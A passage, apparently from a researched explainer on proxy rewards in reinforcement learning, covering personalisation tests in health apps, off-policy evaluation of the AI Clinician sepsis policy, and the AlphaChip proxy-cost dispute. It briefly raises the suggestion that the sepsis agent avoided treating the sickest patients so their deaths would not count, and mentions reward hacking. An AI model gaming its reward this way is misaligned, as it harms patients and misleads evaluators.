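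Trella and colleagues also used the trial's data to build a new simulation, in which they tested the decision to share one model among all users. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds per session with a shared model and 69.4 with a separate model for each person. They conclude that sharing was worthwhile, but the average gain was only a third of a second. At the 25th percentile, the figures were 43.05 and 43.02, a difference well within the margin of error, which gives some reassurance that sharing a model didn't disadvantage users who brush less.

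### Eighteen users who seemed to get personal treatment

Developers often claim that an app like this learns what works for each person. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested that claim for HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with mildly high blood pressure to walk. Five times a day, its algorithm decides whether to send an activity suggestion. The reward is the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes. Unlike Oralytics, HeartSteps learns a separate model for each user.

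Before each decision, the algorithm forecasts how much a suggestion would help. For some users, the forecast stayed above zero for almost the entire study, which could mean the algorithm had learned that suggestions nearly always helped them. The pattern can also arise by chance, because each forecast uses much of the same data as the one before, so a few lucky results early on can keep the forecasts positive for weeks.

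Of the 63 users with enough reliable data, Ghosh and colleagues found 18 whose forecasts were positive at least 90% of the time or at most 10% of the time. They then simulated 500 trials in which suggestions had no effect. For each user, they fitted a model to the real step counts, removed the effect of suggestions, and reran the algorithm with new random choices. They kept the user's recorded circumstances and the variation in steps that the model couldn't explain. About 20% of these trials gave a count at least as extreme as 18, so the count alone is weak evidence of personalisation.

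Separating positive from negative forecasts makes the evidence stronger. Of the 18 users, 17 had mostly positive forecasts and one had mostly negative ones. No simulated trial had as many as 17 users with mostly positive forecasts, and all had more than one with mostly negative forecasts. The combined count hid this difference because negative patterns often arose by chance. One likely reason is that HeartSteps subtracts an allowance for delayed annoyance from each forecast, so a suggestion with no effect can look slightly harmful.

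Ghosh and colleagues also compared each of the 18 users with that user's own simulations. For 13 users, the simulations almost never produced a pattern as extreme as the real one. The other five users' patterns could plausibly have arisen by chance.

They used the same method to check whether the algorithm had learned to treat a user differently in different circumstances. They looked for users whose forecast was higher under one value of a feature at least 90% of the time.

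| Feature | Users assessed | Users with a consistent difference | Comparison with simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether recent step counts at that time of day varied more than usual | 60 | 39 | Higher than in any |
| Whether the user was away from home and work | 12 | 7 | Higher than in any |
| Whether the user had looked at more of the app than usual the day before | 43 | 4 | Lower than is typical by chance |

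The algorithm usually predicted more benefit when a user's steps had been less variable, and when the user was at home or work. The designers had also expected engagement with the app to matter, but the tests did not support this, and all four apparent cases could have occurred by chance. Ghosh and colleagues suggest the team may need to define engagement differently.

The results for variation and location are better evidence of tailoring than the 17 users with mostly positive forecasts. If suggestions nearly always helped those users, always sending them would have worked about as well. The tests also assume that the model of step counts is correct and account only for the randomness in the algorithm's choices. They leave out 28 of the 91 people in the study, whose estimates were unreliable, often because the app could rarely send them suggestions. It is therefore unknown whether HeartSteps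 adapted to the people who were hardest to reach. The reward covers only half an hour, so a suggestion would look successful if it led someone to take an evening walk earlier without walking more in total.

Trella and colleagues ran a similar test on 16 situations in Oralytics. The algorithm came to favour evening prompts for people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that morning prompts didn't help people who already brushed fairly well, had received several prompts and had opened the app. Both patterns were stronger than chance would explain. Chance could explain a third pattern that looked just as promising on a graph. The algorithm seemed to be learning that morning prompts helped poor brushers who had received several prompts and hadn't opened the app, but simulations in which those prompts had no effect produced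 much the same graph.

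## Sepsis treatment policies judged from past records

Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how well a new one would do. It is attractive in intensive care because it avoids trying an untested algorithm on dying patients. Researchers could do this with Oralytics because it sent its prompts partly at random and recorded the probabilities. Doctors in intensive care, however, choose treatments for reasons that the records may not contain.

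Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common test case. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when, and too much of either can do harm.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a reinforcement learning agent to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States.

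They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's data into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 groups, which served as the states. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

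Komorowski and colleagues trained the agent on past records, without having it treat anyone. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to every other state, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They used these counts to simulate how patients respond to treatment and calculated the action with the highest expected return in each state. They did this for 500 different groupings of the data and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on expected return for patients held back from training.

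At the other hospitals, they estimated the value of the policy at 84.5 and the value of the clinicians' own decisions at 56.9. The policy would have given less fluid on average and kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

One can convert these values into death rates. If a share m of patients die and the reward comes after T steps, the expected return is about

γᵀ × (100 − 200m).

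The discount factor was 0.99 and patients in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps, so a value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who did die in hospital. A value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Even without discounting, it corresponds to 8%, so adjusting two familiar treatments would have to prevent at least half of the deaths, which is a good reason to look closely at how the estimate works.

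The test also used a different outcome from the one the researchers cared about most. It counted only deaths in hospital because the other hospitals' records didn't include deaths after discharge. In the Boston data, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so a test like this could miss about two in five deaths within 90 days.

### Reweighting old records

The estimate relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Gazi and colleagues show how to break the probability of a patient's record into two kinds of factor. One is the chance that the patient's condition changes as it did, given the treatment. The other is the chance that the decision-maker chooses that treatment, and a new policy changes only this kind.

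Let π_b be the clinicians' policy and π_e the one under evaluation. If one divides the probability of a record under π_e by its probability under π_b, the factors for the patient's condition cancel. What remains is the importance weight:

w = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

To estimate the new policy's value, multiply each patient's return by that patient's weight and average over all the patients.

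Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, and clinicians give 20 of them a vasopressor, of whom 15 survive. The new policy would give it to everyone. Each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient has a weight of 0. The estimated survival rate is 15 × 5/100 = 75%, the same as among the treated patients. The estimate is reasonable with one decision and 20 treated patients.

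### Six matches in a million

The weights become unmanageably large when there are many decisions. Suppose clinicians choose the new policy's action 30% of the time at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches the policy throughout is 0.3¹⁰, so about 6 records in a million match, each with a weight of about 169,000. A test set of 3,417 patients, the number that Komorowski and colleagues held back in Boston, would have a 2% chance of containing a match.

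Even with a million records, the estimate would be erratic. If six records match the policy and all six patients survive, the estimated survival rate is 102%. If there happen to be five matches instead, the estimate is 85%, and with seven it is 119%. Weighted importance sampling, which was used for the AI Clinician, avoids impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, but its estimate still depends on the same few patients.

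Komorowski and colleagues partly addressed the problem by evaluating a policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so no weight is exactly zero. However, if the policy spreads that 1% evenly over the other 24 actions, a mismatch at one step makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, assuming clinicians chose the two actions equally often.

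The effective sample size expresses how much information remains. A common formula is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 91 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to about 1.2.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of patients with a non-zero weight. They trained their own sepsis policy on the same Boston database, also with 750 states. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, so they weren't typical. They also tried a policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action, but even then only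 167 patients had a non-zero weight.

With 25 patients of equal weight, one more death lowers the estimated survival rate by four percentage points. Choosing the best of 500 policies adds another risk, because the chosen policy may be the one with the luckiest estimate. The estimated value acts like a proxy reward for whoever selects the policy. Testing the chosen policy at other hospitals guards against luck, but not against a bias in the method, which would affect those tests too. When Komorowski and colleagues varied their model of the clinicians' behaviour, the policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

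### Why giving no treatment looked better

The AI Clinician paper also estimated the value of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that this policy beat the clinicians in most of the 500 models. Gottesman and colleagues had found something similar and explained that the only records that match a no-treatment policy throughout are those of patients who never needed the drugs.

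In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accept this explanation for the no-treatment policy but deny that it applies to their own. They argue that if the estimate favoured healthy, untreated patients, their policy would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them.

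The reply doesn't settle the matter, because a policy's score can be based on many patients who were all easy to treat. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 20 are severely ill. Clinicians save 76 of the mild cases and 8 of the severe ones, a survival rate of 84%. A new policy agrees with the clinicians on every mild case and chooses a different treatment for every severe one. Weighted importance sampling uses only the mild cases and estimates the new policy's survival rate at 76/80, or 95%, even though the records contain no evidence of how the other 20 patients would fare under it.

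Jeter and colleagues make this point when they object that the agent isn't evaluated on the hard cases. They also suggest that the agent learned to avoid treating very sick patients so that their deaths wouldn't count against it. That is less convincing, because Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling to evaluate and select policies, not to train them. But training can cause a similar fault in a different way. Gottesman and colleagues' agent tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, looked better.

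Komorowski and colleagues limited this danger by leaving out rare transitions. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians took the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Leaving out rare transitions makes a bizarre recommendation less likely, but it does little to improve the evaluation. If clinicians take the recommended action 5% of the time, only one patient in 400 will receive the recommended action twice in a row.

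### What the doctor saw and the record left out

Importance sampling also assumes that the state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Any such influence missing from the state is a confounder. In this invented example, a high dose lowers every patient's risk of death by ten percentage points. All 100 patients are in the same recorded state, but half of them look worse to the doctor at the bedside.

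| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Looks worse (50 patients) | 40 treated, 16 die | 10 treated, 5 die |
| Looks better (50 patients) | 10 treated, 1 dies | 40 treated, 8 die |
| Everyone | 17 of 50 die (34%) | 13 of 50 die (26%) |

An algorithm without data on how the patients look calculates that doctors chose each dose half the time. It therefore gives a weight of 2 to every patient whose dose matches the policy being judged, and estimates a mortality of 34% for the high dose and 26% for the low one. Actually, 25% would die if everyone got the high dose and 35% if everyone got the low one. Adding a million records would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this error. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes all the confounders, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of which factors matter.

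Summarising the data too coarsely can hide information that the hospital did record. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure falls sharply and recovers after a vasopressor, all within one four-hour window. The summary may show a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor, so the agent could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it an initial compromise with the available data.

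The learned policy also depends on how patients are grouped into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, trained a policy, and repeated this from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A doctor who received the advice would not know that it depended on the random starting point.

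To defend their model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. The simulation predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and almost the right length of stay. This check is useful, but a model can reproduce the results of the clinicians' decisions and still be wrong about the results of different decisions. For the table above, a model that used only the two averages would predict the overall mortality of 30% perfectly.

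### Deaths and departures from the recommended dose

As a second piece of evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses went further above or below them. This pattern does not by itself show that following the recommendations would have saved lives.

Suppose, however, that fluid has no effect on survival. Doctors give half a litre to mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die, and three litres to severely ill patients, of whom 40% die. If an algorithm recommends half a litre for everyone, mortality will be 10% among patients who received the recommended dose and 40% among those who received much more. Following the algorithm's advice would not improve survival, and the difference in mortality reflects only how sick the patients were.

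Gottesman and colleagues used real data to plot mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their trained policy, a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Mortality was lowest near a gap of zero for all three policies, and the three curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable. This was partly because most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the gap was nearly the same as the dose the doctor gave.

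In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues report another fault in their original plot. It averaged the gap between the given and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. They supplied new plots of the total absolute gap, which fix the averaging problem but not the confounding.

Readers could draw the same inference from newer studies. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* describes a model trained on more than 3,500 patients and checked on nearly 11,000 others, with lower mortality among those whose care matched its recommendations. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* covers a reinforcement learning study of vasopressin, a vasopressor. Its headline makes a causal claim, but according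 to the article, no randomised trial has identified the best time to start the drug.

### A reward that waits for survival

Jeter and colleagues also object to the reward. Doctors give vasopressors to correct low blood pressure within minutes, but the agent gets no feedback on blood pressure and is rewarded only at the end, so it can't directly learn the connection between the drugs and blood pressure. In their own version of the system, trained on 5,366 sicker patients, the agent recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure.

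Komorowski and colleagues dismiss that patient as a single, cherry-picked case from a different model. They add that the patient's doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. They defend basing the reward on survival because it "is what matters to patients". Trials have shown that treatments can improve surrogate outcomes such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels while worsening survival.

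This is a fair defence of the reward, which is much closer to the true objective than medical costs or game points are. But giving a single reward at the end of the stay makes evaluation harder. Gottesman and colleagues explain that whole sequences of decisions then need to match the policy. If there were a reward at every step, researchers could learn something from a record that matched for only part of the stay. Without one, they can be left with almost no way to tell from old records whether a policy earns the reward.

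### Groups that doctors treated differently

Past inequality makes the evidence thinner for some patients than for others. Suppose that, among equally ill patients, doctors give an early vasopressor to 40 of 100 people in group A and 10 of 100 in group B. Of those treated, 32 and 6 survive. To estimate survival if everyone got the drug early, each treated patient in group A should have a weight of 2.5 and each in group B a weight of 10. The answer is

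(32 × 2.5 + 6 × 10) / 200 = 70%.

If the states don't include the patient's group, all 50 treated patients get a weight of 4. The estimate then rises to 76%, because group A makes up half of the population but four fifths of the treated patients.

Using the correct weights removes this bias, but the estimate for group B still comes from only ten people. After three such decisions in a row, 6.4% of group A's records would match the policy, compared with 0.1% of group B's. The records therefore contain the least evidence about how a treatment affects the people who rarely received it.

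The values of 84.5 and 56.9 are averages over all patients, so they don't measure how well the AI Clinician would serve any particular group. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a different sepsis system on subgroups, but defined them by case complexity, not by race or sex. Their system finds similar past patients and ranks 12 treatment plans by predicted mortality. They used weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients.

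| Patients | Value of the system's advice minus clinicians' value (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Viable treatments vary widely | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Abnormal signs in several organ systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| Many viable treatments | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| High overall severity of illness | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

In the second and third rows, the system did significantly worse than it did for other patients, though not clearly worse than the clinicians. A hospital that looked only at the top row would expect the system to help in the same cases where its advice was least reliable. The method's problems also affect these figures, and patients with many plausible treatments are also the ones whose records are least likely to match.

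### From old records to the bedside

Sivaraman and colleagues then tested how such advice affects doctors' choices. They gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases and compared their choices with ratings from five sepsis experts. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation, the rate was 56.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate was 47.9% when they saw several options to consider and 42.9% when they saw options to avoid.

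Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have been right only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring dose, and those choices were often better. Importance sampling estimates the outcomes if doctors obeyed a policy, which may be quite different from the outcomes when they read its advice. However, the experiment measured agreement with experts on paper, and its decisions did not affect any patient's survival.

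Two studies were designed to test the AI Clinician in hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two British hospital trusts that first runs the software in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty don't see its recommendations, and later displays them to find out whether doctors accept them. A follow-up study, listed in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, has 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. Its aim, according to its protocol, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, is to confirm that the software runs reliably in four intensive care units. No results from this study appear to be public. Neither study assigns patients at random to care with or without the recommendations, so neither can show whether the software saves lives.

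Randomised trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressor. The ARISE FLUIDS trial, described in the protocol *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, randomly assigns patients to receive either vasopressors early with restricted fluids or more fluid first. Random assignment makes sicker patients equally likely to end up in either group, which removes the confounding that reweighting records cannot rule out.

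When Komorowski and colleagues replied to their critics in 2019, they cited a new trial in which earlier vasopressors improved control of shock. By their own argument about short-term measures, this improvement did not guarantee better survival. The review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* has since found that early vasopressors reduce fluid use and raise blood pressure sooner, but that two adequately powered randomised trials showed no improvement in survival. Results from observational studies conflicted, which the review attributes mainly to differences in how sick the patients were and how researchers defined early treatment.

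These trials applied one strategy to everybody, so they don't refute the AI Clinician, which tailors doses to each patient. According to the review, early vasopressors may benefit patients in true septic shock with very relaxed blood vessels. A learned policy might be able to identify these patients. To find out, researchers would have to randomise patients, or whole hospital units, to care with or without the policy's advice and compare death rates.

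## Chip layouts optimised for a quick estimate of quality

A chip designer can test any layout in software, but each test takes hours, and a reinforcement learning agent needs thousands of results to learn from. Google therefore trained its chip-placement agent, later named AlphaChip, on an estimate of layout quality that takes about a second to compute. Researchers still disagree about whether layouts that score better on this estimate make better chips, and about whether the agent improved on older methods.

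### A second for the estimate, hours for the chip

A block of a chip contains large components called macros, such as memory arrays, and up to millions of smaller standard cells. The positions of the macros affect the chip's speed, power use and area. But designers learn these results only after other software has placed the cells and routed the wires, which can take many hours per layout, according to Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a set of slides, Groeneveld puts it at four to eight hours and guesses that the reinforcement learning agent evaluates about 25,000 layouts in a six-hour run. Placing and routing that many layouts one after another, at four hours each, would take more than 11 years.

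The agent that Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* places macros on a grid one at a time. A quick method then places clusters of standard cells, and the agent receives its reward:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density).

The sum in brackets is the proxy cost. To estimate wire length, the software draws the smallest rectangle around each set of connected pins and adds its width and height. Pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), for example, contribute 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion is the demand for wiring in each region relative to the space available, and density is how crowded the components are.

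Google's published result for Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, has a proxy cost of 0.098 + 0.5 × 0.868 + 0.5 × 0.511, or about 0.79. Wire length, the first term, makes up only an eighth of that, so the weights on the other two terms matter a lot. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) found that the Nature article gave a congestion weight of 0.01, while the code Google later released used 0.5.

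The proxy cost is a surrogate reward for the final results. Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) argue in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up with several Google co-authors, that an agent can learn from approximate feedback. They write that what matters is how well the feedback correlates with the final evaluation.

### How well the estimate ranks good layouts

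Kendall rank correlation, or τ, measures how far two lists agree on the order of the same items. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for driving rewards, it is the number of pairs the lists order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose four layouts have proxy costs of 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 and use 503, 506, 504 and 505 milliwatts. The proxy cost orders four of the six pairs correctly. It ranks the second layout ahead of the third and fourth, which use less power, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

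In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues applied this test to Google's agent. They trained it from scratch on Ariane in an academic 7-nanometre technology, collected 30 layouts with a proxy cost below 1.0, and put each through a commercial design tool. Their earlier study used a 45-nanometre version of Ariane. In the table, slack is the time a signal has to spare, so negative slack means the signal arrives late. The last column assumes no ties.

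| Final metric | τ, earlier study | τ, updated study | Pairs ordered correctly, updated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wire length | 0.257 | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 | 66% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.200 | 0.051 | 53% |
| Total negative slack | 0.048 | 0.090 | 55% |
| Standard-cell area | −0.010 | 0.058 | 53% |

The correlation improved for wire length and even more for power, but worsened for the slowest signal. The cause is unclear because both the technology and the version of Google's software had changed. With 30 layouts, unrelated rankings would give a τ between about −0.25 and 0.25 95% of the time. The proxy cost therefore gives some information about wire length and power, but the test found no clear relationship with timing or area.

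In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) had already disputed the earlier figures. They pointed out that the correlation was positive for every metric except area, which their method treats as a constraint instead of optimising it. They also argued that machine learning often uses weak proxies, such as next-word prediction for training language models. They objected that the study covered only one chip in an old technology, for which the weights probably needed adjusting, and that it left out layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9 without explaining why. The newer test answers the objection about technology, but it still covers one chip and has a cut-off.

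A cut-off tends to lower the correlation. Suppose six layouts have proxy costs of 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and use 506, 505, 504, 520, 530 and 540 milliwatts respectively. The proxy cost orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, so τ is 0.6. All three mistakes are among the first three layouts, so a cut-off that keeps only those layouts lowers τ to −1.

The full range matters early in training, when the agent still has to learn to avoid bad layouts. Later, the agent and the designer are choosing among good ones. In the example, the layout with the lowest proxy cost uses the most power of the three good layouts. If the correlation is weak in this range, further reductions in proxy cost are poor evidence of progress. A weak correlation doesn't mean that the agent is reward hacking, because its layouts may be no worse than before.

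The result also depends on the sample of layouts. Cheng and colleagues list nine training runs for Ariane in the 7-nanometre technology, which may overlap with those in the larger test, with proxy costs between 0.934 and 0.965. In these nine runs, the proxy cost orders 31 of 36 pairs correctly for total negative slack, which gives a τ of 0.72, compared with 0.09 in the larger test. Nine runs are too few to overturn the larger test, but the difference suggests that 0.09 is not a precise estimate.

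### Who had the better method?

The Nature article reported that the agent produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. It also reported better results than RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting changes that make it worse. But Markov (2023) concluded that the agent lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

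Markov relied on the earlier study by Cheng and colleagues and on an unpublished draft from another team at Google. Goldie and colleagues reply that an internal committee found the draft's conclusions unsupported by its experiments. They add that Markov co-wrote the draft and works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he disclosed neither fact. Goldie and colleagues also have a stake, since they are defending their own method.

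Their main objection to the study by Cheng and colleagues is that it didn't run the method as described in Nature. The updated assessment changed several of the settings they criticised.

| | Google's Nature article | Earlier assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 chip blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released model, plus the group's own |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
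| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Technology | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Pre-training lets the agent practise on other blocks before it places the target block. Goldie and colleagues compare omitting this step to testing a Go program that has never been trained on a game. They report that on Ariane, an untrained agent needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained agent produced in six. Cheng and colleagues respond that Google's documentation had described results without pre-training as comparable to or better than the published ones, and that the Nature article showed no benefit from pre-training in final chip metrics.

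The group's tests of pre-training gave mixed results. Pre-training brought no clear gain in speed on three versions of Ariane. On a version four times as large, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, but both pre-trained agents learned to place the chip. Google's released model, trained on varied blocks, also did better than the group's own, which was trained on variations of the test chip. This supports Google's claim that pre-training on a variety of chips helps.

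Cheng and colleagues cite advice from Google researchers that eight GPUs are enough for the batch size used in the Nature paper, and that extra programs collecting experience only speed up training. They also doubled the recommended number of training iterations, because Goldie and colleagues had complained that earlier runs stopped too soon. When they trained the agent on Google's public version of Ariane, it reached proxy costs of 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 starting from the released model, both better than the 0.787 in Google's documentation. A faulty setup is therefore unlikely to explain their other results.

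They then compared the methods on three designs in three technologies. Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's pre-trained agent in six of the nine cases and shorter routed wires in seven, but the agent had less total negative slack in six. Since annealing optimises the same proxy cost, its lower scores show that it is a good optimiser, not that it makes better chips. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that annealing remains superior is well supported for proxy cost and wire length, but less so for timing. (In repeated runs on Ariane, annealing did have better timing on average, but against an agent trained from scratch.)

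The proxy and the outcome conflict most for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the 45-nanometre technology. Computing time counts each GPU as ten processors and excludes pre-training.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| Google's agent, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
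| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.6 |
| Google's agent, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | – |

On BlackParrot, annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the reverse is true for the human expert. The proxy cost ranks only two of the 15 pairs of layouts in the same order as total negative slack does, which gives a Kendall's τ of about −0.73. BlackParrot is an extreme case, but τ is still about −0.07 for the largest design in the same technology.

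One reason may be that the proxy cost rewards reductions in congestion that the chip doesn't need. On the larger designs, the agent's layouts had less estimated congestion than the human ones, but the design software could route both with few or no rule violations. The human layouts still did better on the final metrics in five of six cases.

Commercial software is a harder baseline to agree on. Goldie and colleagues object to comparing their method with closed-source software that was released years later and might have built on their work. Cheng and colleagues reply that the commercial placer was available from 2019, and that versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 gave similar results on Ariane. Google ran a blind comparison in May 2020, in which engineers judged layouts for 20 chip blocks by their final metrics. The agent beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1,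 with four ties. Google says licence terms prevent it from publishing the comparison, so outsiders cannot check it.

Newer evidence favours Google in the dispute over whether the agent was getting help from another tool. The earlier assessment suggested that it was, because giving the agent's preparation software an initial placement of the chip shortened the chip's wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues later removed the initial placement on one of their own blocks and saw no loss of quality. Cheng and colleagues' updated test on Ariane also found no benefit from it.

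### Evidence from production chips

Google says it used 10 of the agent's layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p, 25 in Trillium and 7 in its Axion processors. TPUs are the chips that run much of Google's AI. MediaTek, another chipmaker, said in 2024 that it had extended the method for its own designs. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project by using inferior layouts to support a research paper, and say the TPU team took a long time to trust the agent.

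This is good evidence that the layouts were usable, and probably the strongest evidence in Google's favour. But Google hasn't released the layouts, the final metrics of the alternatives or the number of layouts its engineers rejected, so outsiders can't tell how much better the chips became, or whether annealing with the same engineering effort would have done as well. The critics' test chips may not resemble Google's blocks, though the data for the newer ones are public.

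### How the Nature review ended

In September 2023, Nature added a note to the article saying that its editors were investigating concerns, and began a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues say an editor told them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the authors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum and the release of a pre-trained model.

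The outcome did not end the dispute. *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, in Data Center Dynamics, reports that an expert who had reviewed the original article withdrew a commentary praising it, and that Markov said none of the major concerns had been addressed. The journal's decision leaves the article standing, but it isn't an independent replication. Goldie and colleagues say that another team at Google reproduced the results before releasing the code. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders.

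A journal of the engineering society IEEE accepted their updated assessment in December 2025, after two rounds of peer review. Other researchers have replicated its annealing results. Google's 2024 reply came before this version, so its complaints about missing pre-training and peer review no longer apply.

### Keeping twenty layouts instead of one

If the proxy can separate bad layouts from good ones but can't reliably rank the good ones, a designer can use it to make a shortlist and run the full design software only on those layouts. But a shortlist of nearly identical layouts would offer little choice. *DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards an agent for finding layouts that differ from one another. Its only proxy for quality is estimated wire length.

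The agent first looks for layouts with short wire lengths. It then gets a bonus for a layout that differs from the good ones it has already found, but only if the layout's wire length is within 5% of the best from the first phase. The difference is the distance each macro has moved divided by its diagonal, so moving a 3-by-4 macro by 10 units counts as 2. Larger macros count for more. The bonus is capped to keep the agent from accepting longer wires in order to make a layout more different.

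Zhou and colleagues compared DiversePlace with EfficientPlace, an earlier agent without this bonus, on a version of Ariane. They trained each agent three times, took the 20 layouts with the shortest estimated wires from each training run, and put them through the full design process. The table shows the average maximum clock speed of the layout chosen under each of two rules.

| How to choose from the 20 layouts | EfficientPlace | DiversePlace |
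|---|---|---|
| Shortest estimated wire length | 182.25 MHz | 182.65 MHz |
| Fastest in the full design process | 183.73 MHz | 184.19 MHz |

Choosing layouts by their real outcome raised the speed by about 0.8% for both agents, while switching to DiversePlace raised it by about 0.25%. Most of the gain on this chip therefore came from testing several layouts properly, which also helps an agent that doesn't seek diversity.

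Diversity may help more when a designer can run only a few tests. Of DiversePlace's 60 layouts, 21 were at least as good as EfficientPlace's median on both speed and wire length, compared with 11 of EfficientPlace's 60. If a designer tested three layouts at random, the chance of finding at least one that good would be about 73% with DiversePlace and 46% with EfficientPlace. These figures come from one chip and three training runs, so they are weak evidence of how large the advantage would be on a modern production design.

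## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

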